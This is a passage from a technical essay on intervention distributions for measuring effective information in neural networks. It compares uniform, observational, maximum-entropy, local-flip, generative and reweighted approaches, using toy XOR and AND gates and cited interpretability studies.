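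Scores for single units and connections remain correlational when units share inputs, as with the copying gate whose output depended on only one of its ten units. They can still help an experimenter decide where to intervene, although only the intervention can confirm the effect. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) describes experiments that measured how much information about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, flowed along each connection of a trained network. Removing the connections with larger flows reduced bias in the output more.

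Continuous layers again raise the problem of infinite information, and binning again only partly solves it. If the bins are so fine that each of 10,000 test images falls in its own cell in both layers, the score is 13.3 bits for any pair of layers, trained or not.

The alternative is to add noise. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) counts only the information about the input that would survive in the activations if Gaussian noise were added to the weights, with more noise on the weights that affect the output least. It also calls its quantity "effective information", but this is different from the other quantities with that name. The result depends on the overall noise level, so the experimenter again has to choose a scale.

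Estimates for large layers also require a lot of data, even with the Gaussian formula. If two layers of 500 units are independent, 10,000 independent samples still give an estimate of about 19 bits on average, and 1,000 samples give an infinite one. The terms in Ψ are much less vulnerable to this problem because each pairs a single unit with a feature of only a few dimensions, which is a large part of Ψ's appeal for networks of this size.

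The Gaussian formula captures only linear dependence. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of an input $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. If the distribution of $x$ is symmetric around zero, $|x|$ is uncorrelated with $x$, so the formula gives 0 bits even though $x$ determines $|x|$ exactly.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have scored the same trained layer under both a uniform and an observational distribution. Marrow and colleagues used only uniform noise, while Rajpal and Goodman used only recorded activity. Barrett and Seth's table compares the two kinds of distribution, but on linear networks not trained on data.

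In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing whether noise can replace data. They fed Gaussian noise into the inputs of trained networks, let it pass through every layer, and measured the mutual information across each connection. They then removed the units with the lowest total mutual information. On two colour-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the error rose slightly less than with competing methods.

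In early experiments on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the method did worse. Ferianc and colleagues link this to the images' many black pixels, which make the data very unlike Gaussian noise. The explanation is plausible, but they give no figures for these experiments and didn't repeat the scoring with real images, so they can't separate the effect of the noise from other differences between the data sets.

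Comparing the two scores directly would take little computation. The last step of Marrow and colleagues' MNIST network goes from six units to five, so 2 bins per unit give 64 possible input cells and 32 output cells, few enough for the roughly 30,600 training images to give a usable estimate. An experimenter could run the images and the uniform noise through the same weights, with the same bins, and repeat the measurement during training. Two bins per unit are crude, but they would show whether the two scores rise and fall together.

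## Intervention distributions fitted to recorded activations

Data-conditioned intervention distributions fall between the uniform distribution, which doesn't depend on the recorded activations, and the observational distribution, which reproduces them exactly. They take some properties from the recordings and let the experimenter choose the others. The table shows scores for two earlier circuits, the XOR gate whose two inputs always agree and the AND gate whose ten inputs always agree, with every input on half the time.

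| How the experimenter chooses patterns | Taken from the data | XOR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns equally often | Nothing | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |
| Each unit separately, at its recorded frequency | Single-unit frequencies | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |
| A recorded pattern with at most one unit flipped | The surroundings of recorded patterns | 0.918 bits | 0.267 bits |
| Recorded patterns, as often as they occur | Everything | 0 bits | 1 bit |
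| Whichever distribution gives the highest score | Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first two rows are identical. Matching the frequencies of single units does not repair the broken correlations between them.

### Maximum entropy with constraints from the data

The maximum-entropy principle allows constraints, so an experimenter can derive them from recorded activations. The weakest such constraint is each unit's range. The experimenter draws values uniformly between the unit's lowest and highest recorded activations. This gives a ReLU unit an upper limit, but that limit is the single most extreme value recorded. If one outlier doubles the range of a linear unit, effective information (EI) rises by one bit.

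A stronger constraint fixes how often each unit takes each of its values. The entropy of a whole pattern can't exceed the sum of the single-unit entropies,

$$H(X) \le \sum_i H(X_i)$$

and the two are equal only when the units are independent. The maximum-entropy distribution under this constraint therefore draws every unit separately. An experimenter can produce it by shuffling, which takes each unit's value from a different recording. Maximising entropy is itself what breaks the correlations, because it discards everything that the constraints don't mention. In the earlier example of two units with 8 bins, matching the ranges and frequencies leaves the 1.75 bits due to correlations untouched.

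Matching each unit's distribution separately can still work if the experimenter starts from a complete natural activation pattern. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) multiply each unit's activation by one constant and add another, choosing the constants so that the unit's distribution on toxic prompts matches its distribution on harmless ones. With 32 sentences of each kind, this made the language model Gemma2-2B 5.5 times less toxic. Rescaling a unit by a positive constant preserves its correlations with other units, whereas shuffling its values destroys them.

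We can next constrain the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how each pair of units varies together. The maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and covariance is a Gaussian. If the natural patterns fill a ten-dimensional ball, which uniform noise almost always misses, a Gaussian with matched covariance lands outside it only about 29% of the time.

For a linear layer $y = Wx + \varepsilon$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each output, the matched Gaussian gives

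$$I(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\Big(I + \frac{W\Sigma W^\top}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $I$ inside the determinant is the identity matrix. No other distribution with the same covariance gives more, so this score is an upper limit on what the layer transmits in use. Nonlinear layers offer no such guarantee.

Pairwise constraints are enough in the two toy circuits. If every pair of units must agree as often as in the recordings, only "all on" and "all off" remain possible, so XOR scores 0 bits and AND scores 1 bit. They fail for three units that are each on half the time if the number of units on is always even. Any two of these units are independent, so the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the means and covariances is again uniform. A gate that detects an odd number of active units then scores 1 bit, although it never switches on in use.

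Real activations also have structure that a Gaussian doesn't capture. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) calculated the mean and covariance of 32,000 activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and drew random points from the matching Gaussian. They then moved 1,000 real activations in small steps towards either another real activation or a Gaussian point, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. The two kinds of target were about equally far away. On average, the fastest change came at step 41 when moving towards a real activation and at step 52 when moving towards a Gaussian point.

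Giglemiani and colleagues also perturbed each kind of point. Real activations sit on a plateau, a region in which small changes hardly affect the final layer. The plateaus around Gaussian points were less distinct. The model therefore responds differently to real activations and Gaussian points, even though the two have the same mean and covariance. Software that screens patches with a fitted Gaussian, as *reward-lens* does, would not detect this difference, because samples from that Gaussian have typical distances by construction.

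### Small steps from natural patterns

An experimenter can also start from recorded patterns and change them slightly, instead of matching statistics. Comolatti and Hoel's local distribution does this. For a layer of 100 two-valued units and one allowed change, it covers only 101 patterns for each recording: the recorded pattern and the 100 that differ from it in one unit. In their own model system, measures of causation behaved similarly under local, uniform and observational distributions, and they suggest local interventions as a substitute for trying every state that requires less computation.

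The toy circuits show that this agreement is not general. Each natural pattern of the XOR gate has two neighbours, and the inputs differ in both, so the gate switches on in two trials out of three. The AND gate switches on for only one of the 11 patterns around "all on" and none of the 11 around "all off", or one trial in 22. With 100 inputs it would be one in 202, and the score would drop to 0.045 bits, because equal weighting within a neighbourhood makes natural patterns rarer as the layer gets wider.

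The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the share of trials in which to flip a unit. In the next table, each trial starts from a random natural pattern, and the experimenter flips exactly one unit in the chosen share of trials.

| Share of trials with a flip | XOR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

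Nothing in the network determines the right share, but a steep rise in the score from zero, as in the XOR column, reveals a pathway that natural patterns don't use.

These scores pool the trials from all the natural patterns. Comolatti and Hoel instead define their distribution around a single actual state, and scoring each state separately leaves out the differences between natural patterns. Without any flips, every separate score would be zero, even for a layer that transmits a lot of information.

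For continuous systems, *Causal Geometry* breaks the score down by location. Suppose an experimenter can set a unit's activation $x$ with a typical error of $\delta$ and measure its effect $f(x)$ with a typical error of $\epsilon$. The information lost at $x$, in bits, is

$$l(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2 f'(x)^2}\right)$$

where $f'(x)$ is the slope of the response. Chvykov and Hoel's "geometric" EI is the most that the interventions could convey at the precision $\delta$, minus the average loss. If the two errors are equal, a slope of 1 loses half a bit and a slope of 0.01 loses 6.6 bits.

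Chvykov and Hoel average the loss over a uniform distribution of interventions, which they regard as conceptually necessary. The formula gives a loss at each point, so an experimenter could instead average it over recorded activation patterns. With ReLU units, the average would still be infinite, because a unit that is off has zero slope, which makes the loss at that point infinite. Chvykov and Hoel acknowledge that their score can also be negative outside the nearly deterministic case for which they derived it.

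Even a small step can leave the manifold if it goes in the wrong direction. Suppose again that a language model's activations fill a flat 30-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional stream. A step in a random direction has on average only 0.7% of its squared length inside the slice. To test natural variation, the experimenter has to restrict the steps to directions in which the recorded activations vary.

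Steps can also be too small. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that language models' activations after the first layer fall into regions within which the output barely changes. The boundaries between regions become sharper with training and with model size. A step that stayed inside one region would barely affect the output, even though a step into another prompt's region would change the prediction.

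The result depends on where the experimenter measures the effect. A straight path between two prompts typically crosses only one boundary where the model's output changes, but hundreds or thousands of internal gates switch along the way. EI usually compares adjacent layers, so it could register much of this switching even where the output stays the same.

Sensitivity varies with direction as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in six language models towards chosen directions, keeping the length fixed, until a late layer's response crossed a threshold. Some directions represented a concept such as gender or wealth, which they obtained by averaging the differences between paired prompts. They modelled the response as depending on

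$$\sum_i w_i|v_i|^p$$

where $v_i$ is the size of the change along direction $i$ and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. With $p = 2$, no set of directions is special. Random directions gave a $p$ of about 2, while concept directions gave about 2.3.

If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture of them has to go only about 5% further than either alone to produce the same response. But random noise mixes many more directions. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 1,000 concept directions, the mixture would have to go about 57% further. Small random steps may therefore understate how strongly a layer responds to changes in the concepts it represents.

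### Noise at the network's input

Noise at the network's input produces only activation patterns the network can reach. Ferianc and colleagues used such noise to decide which units to remove from trained networks. They chose Gaussian over uniform noise, reasoning that it more closely resembles real data.

They tested it on 24 small ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on SVHN. They passed 5,000 noise samples through each network, rescaled each layer's activations by their observed range, and sorted them into 32 bins. The method did better than five alternatives, including random removal and removal by weight size, but they describe the improvement as marginal. It was clearest when they removed few units. Removing more than about 70% raised the error with every method.

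The experiment gives little evidence about which change helped, since Ferianc and colleagues report no comparison with uniform noise or with noise injected at each layer. Their estimates also have a large error. Each connection has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ cells with about five samples per cell, so chance alone makes unrelated units appear to share a few hundredths of a bit. A unit in the first hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 such connections, and their errors add up to roughly 100 bits, while the true total is below one bit if the weights are spread evenly. The error is similar for every unit, so the ranking may still hold, but the scores can't be used as measurements of causal strength.

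The method also got worse with depth. Ferianc and colleagues attribute this to scoring each connection as if it were independent of the others, an assumption that becomes less accurate in later layers.

Whether noise at the input preserves a correlation depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose the XOR gate's inputs agree because an earlier layer copies one input bit into both units. They then agree on every input, so the gate scores 0 bits. If each unit instead copies its own input bit, and the two bits agree only in the data, random inputs break the agreement and the gate scores 1 bit. The AND gate scores 1 bit in the first case and 0.011 in the second.

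In images, much of the correlation comes from the data. Suppose a unit adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, and every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the unit's sum is then about nine times as large across the images as it is under independent noise with the same variance per pixel. Independent noise at the input therefore moves units that respond to broad patterns of light and dark much less than real images do, and so understates their effects.

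### Generative models of activations

A generative model learns a distribution from examples and produces new samples from it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model common in image generation, on a billion residual-stream activations from a middle layer of a Llama language model. They mixed each activation with Gaussian noise and trained a network to predict the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a sample, they started with pure noise and repeatedly stepped opposite to the predicted direction.

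This approach doesn't assume that activations follow a Gaussian or any other simple distribution. The samples were checked by measuring the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones.

| Activations compared with real ones | Llama model with 1 billion parameters | Llama model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Samples from the best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
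| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The samples have a lower Fréchet distance to real activations than the reconstructions do, even though the reconstructions start from real activations. But the Fréchet distance uses only the means and covariances of the two sets. A Gaussian fitted to the same activations should score close to the first row, and GPT-2 responded differently to points from such a Gaussian. The distance therefore can't show that diffusion captures the structure a Gaussian misses. Looking for plateaus around the generated activations would be a better test.

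Other experiments by Giglemiani and colleagues show why one test isn't enough. They built synthetic activations by replacing the sparse autoencoder features in a real activation with features that occur about as often. When they also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others, moving toward the synthetic activations changed the final layer fastest at step 43, close to step 41 for real activations. But the synthetic activations had weaker plateaus than real ones.

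The evidence is stronger for using a diffusion model to correct an existing activation. Luo and colleagues mix the activation with noise in equal parts and then remove the noise in 20 steps. When they did this to real activations and put them back into the 8-billion-parameter model, its loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. Applying the correction after steering made the text more fluent for the same strength of the intended concept, as judged by another language model.

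Correction can undo the intervention whose causal strength is being measured. If an experimenter sets the XOR gate's inputs to disagree, a good correction will make them agree again, and the experiment will no longer test the chosen setting. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model change the intervention more.

A perfect generative model would reproduce the observational distribution, so it would give 0 bits for XOR and 1 bit for AND. A generative model could supply as many samples as needed, which would help with estimation, but any systematic difference from the observational score would come from the model's errors. Luo and colleagues' model also generates each token's activation independently of the rest of the text. Replacing a whole prompt's activations with such samples would break the correlations between positions, much as shuffling breaks those between units.

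### The distribution that transmits the most

Computing channel capacity means searching for the intervention distribution that maximizes the mutual information between interventions and their effects, rather than choosing a distribution in advance. The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from any distribution and repeatedly shifts weight towards inputs whose effects differ most from the average across all inputs. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* instead tried millions of random distributions and then used gradient ascent.

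Hoel distinguishes this from causal capacity, the highest EI that any description of the system can reach. Each description uses a uniform distribution over its own states, so grouping states or leaving some out changes how often the experimenter sets the system to each underlying state. In one of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead to a random state and the other two always return to themselves.

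| Intervention distribution | Information |
|---|---|
| All eight states equally often | 0.63 bits |
| Only the two reliable states, equally often | 1 bit |
| The six random states as one group, used as often as each reliable state | 1.21 bits |
| Any distribution allowed (channel capacity) | 1.25 bits |

The best distribution uses the random states in about 21% of trials. They are unreliable, but they work as a third signal because they usually lead to outcomes that the reliable states never produce. Causal capacity can't exceed channel capacity, because each description allows only certain distributions.

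Capacity avoids the AND gate's near-zero score, but it does not depend on the data, so the XOR gate scores a full bit for a response that never occurs. More than one intervention distribution may also achieve capacity. For the AND gate, the experimenter must turn all ten inputs on in half the trials, but can use any of the other 1,023 patterns in the rest. For a ReLU unit with no upper limit, capacity also requires a constraint on the size of the input. If that constraint is a fixed variance and the next unit is linear with Gaussian noise, the distribution that achieves capacity is the same Gaussian that maximises entropy.

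An experimenter can make capacity depend on the data by allowing only recorded activation patterns. For a deterministic layer, this restricted capacity is $\log_2$ of the number of distinct outputs in the recordings, which is 0 bits for XOR and 1 bit for AND. It also avoids the earlier problem with the digit classifier, whose score fell when most of the images were zeros. The classifier's restricted capacity is 2.32 bits as long as all five digits occur. However, one stray recording can affect the capacity as much as a thousand ordinary ones, and finer bins still raise the score.

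### Reweighting the recordings

Reweighting keeps the recorded patterns but counts rare ones more heavily. Suppose $p(x)$ is how often a pattern occurs, $u(x)$ is how often the experimenter wants it to occur, and $g(x)$ is any quantity measured on it. Then

$$\sum_x u(x)\,g(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,g(x)$$

so weighting each recording by $u/p$ gives the average under the desired distribution. This works only if every pattern with a positive $u$ also has a positive $p$.

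In the flickering lamp example, if the switch is up in only 10 of 1,000 observations, the mutual information between the switch and the bulb is 0.06 bits. Weighting the two positions equally raises this to 0.61 bits, which is the EI, apart from sampling error. But each "up" observation then counts about 100 times as much as each "down" one, so the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 40. If the switch were never up in the data, reweighting could not recover the EI at all.

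Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, use this idea for systems they can only observe. Their method, NIS+, compresses a system's state into a few variables $y_t$ and trains a network to predict how these change. Under a uniform distribution over $y_t$,

$$EI = H(Y_t) - H(Y_t|Y_{t+1})$$

The first term is constant, so they maximise EI by making the present state easy to recover from the next one. They train a second network to recover it and weight the network's errors by $u/p$. They estimate $p$ by placing a narrow Gaussian on each sample and summing the Gaussians. They repeat the estimate every 1,000 passes through the data because the compression keeps changing. With more than ten variables, they first have to reduce the number of dimensions.

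In one test, Yang and colleagues simulated an epidemic but left out of the training data all cases in which a third or less of the population was still healthy. NIS+ predicted the complete data better than the alternatives. Reweighting can't explain its success in the missing region because there was no training data there to weight. The network must have extrapolated from the remaining data, which is feasible because the epidemic's equations are smooth. NIS+ also outperformed versions of the other models with the same reweighting, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to its invertible encoder.

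The final EI calculation also relies on extrapolation. It samples points uniformly from a box large enough to contain all the data and measures the trained network's gradients there, including where there is no data. Yang and colleagues warn that insufficient training can lead to false findings of causal emergence. The method would fail on the XOR gate because the recordings contain no cases where the gate's inputs disagree. Reweighting the recordings could not show what happens in those cases, and a model trained on the recordings would have no examples of the gate switching on.

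The experimenter can apply uniform noise directly to a trained neural network, so reweighting isn't needed to approximate it. Reweighting is more useful for evening out the frequencies of natural patterns while keeping their correlations. One could give each occupied cell the same total weight, but in a wide layer almost every recording has its own cell, so the weights would change almost nothing. Weighting by a known property of the inputs avoids this problem. In the digit example, giving each digit the same total weight brings the score back up from 0.67 to 2.32 bits without creating any unnatural patterns.
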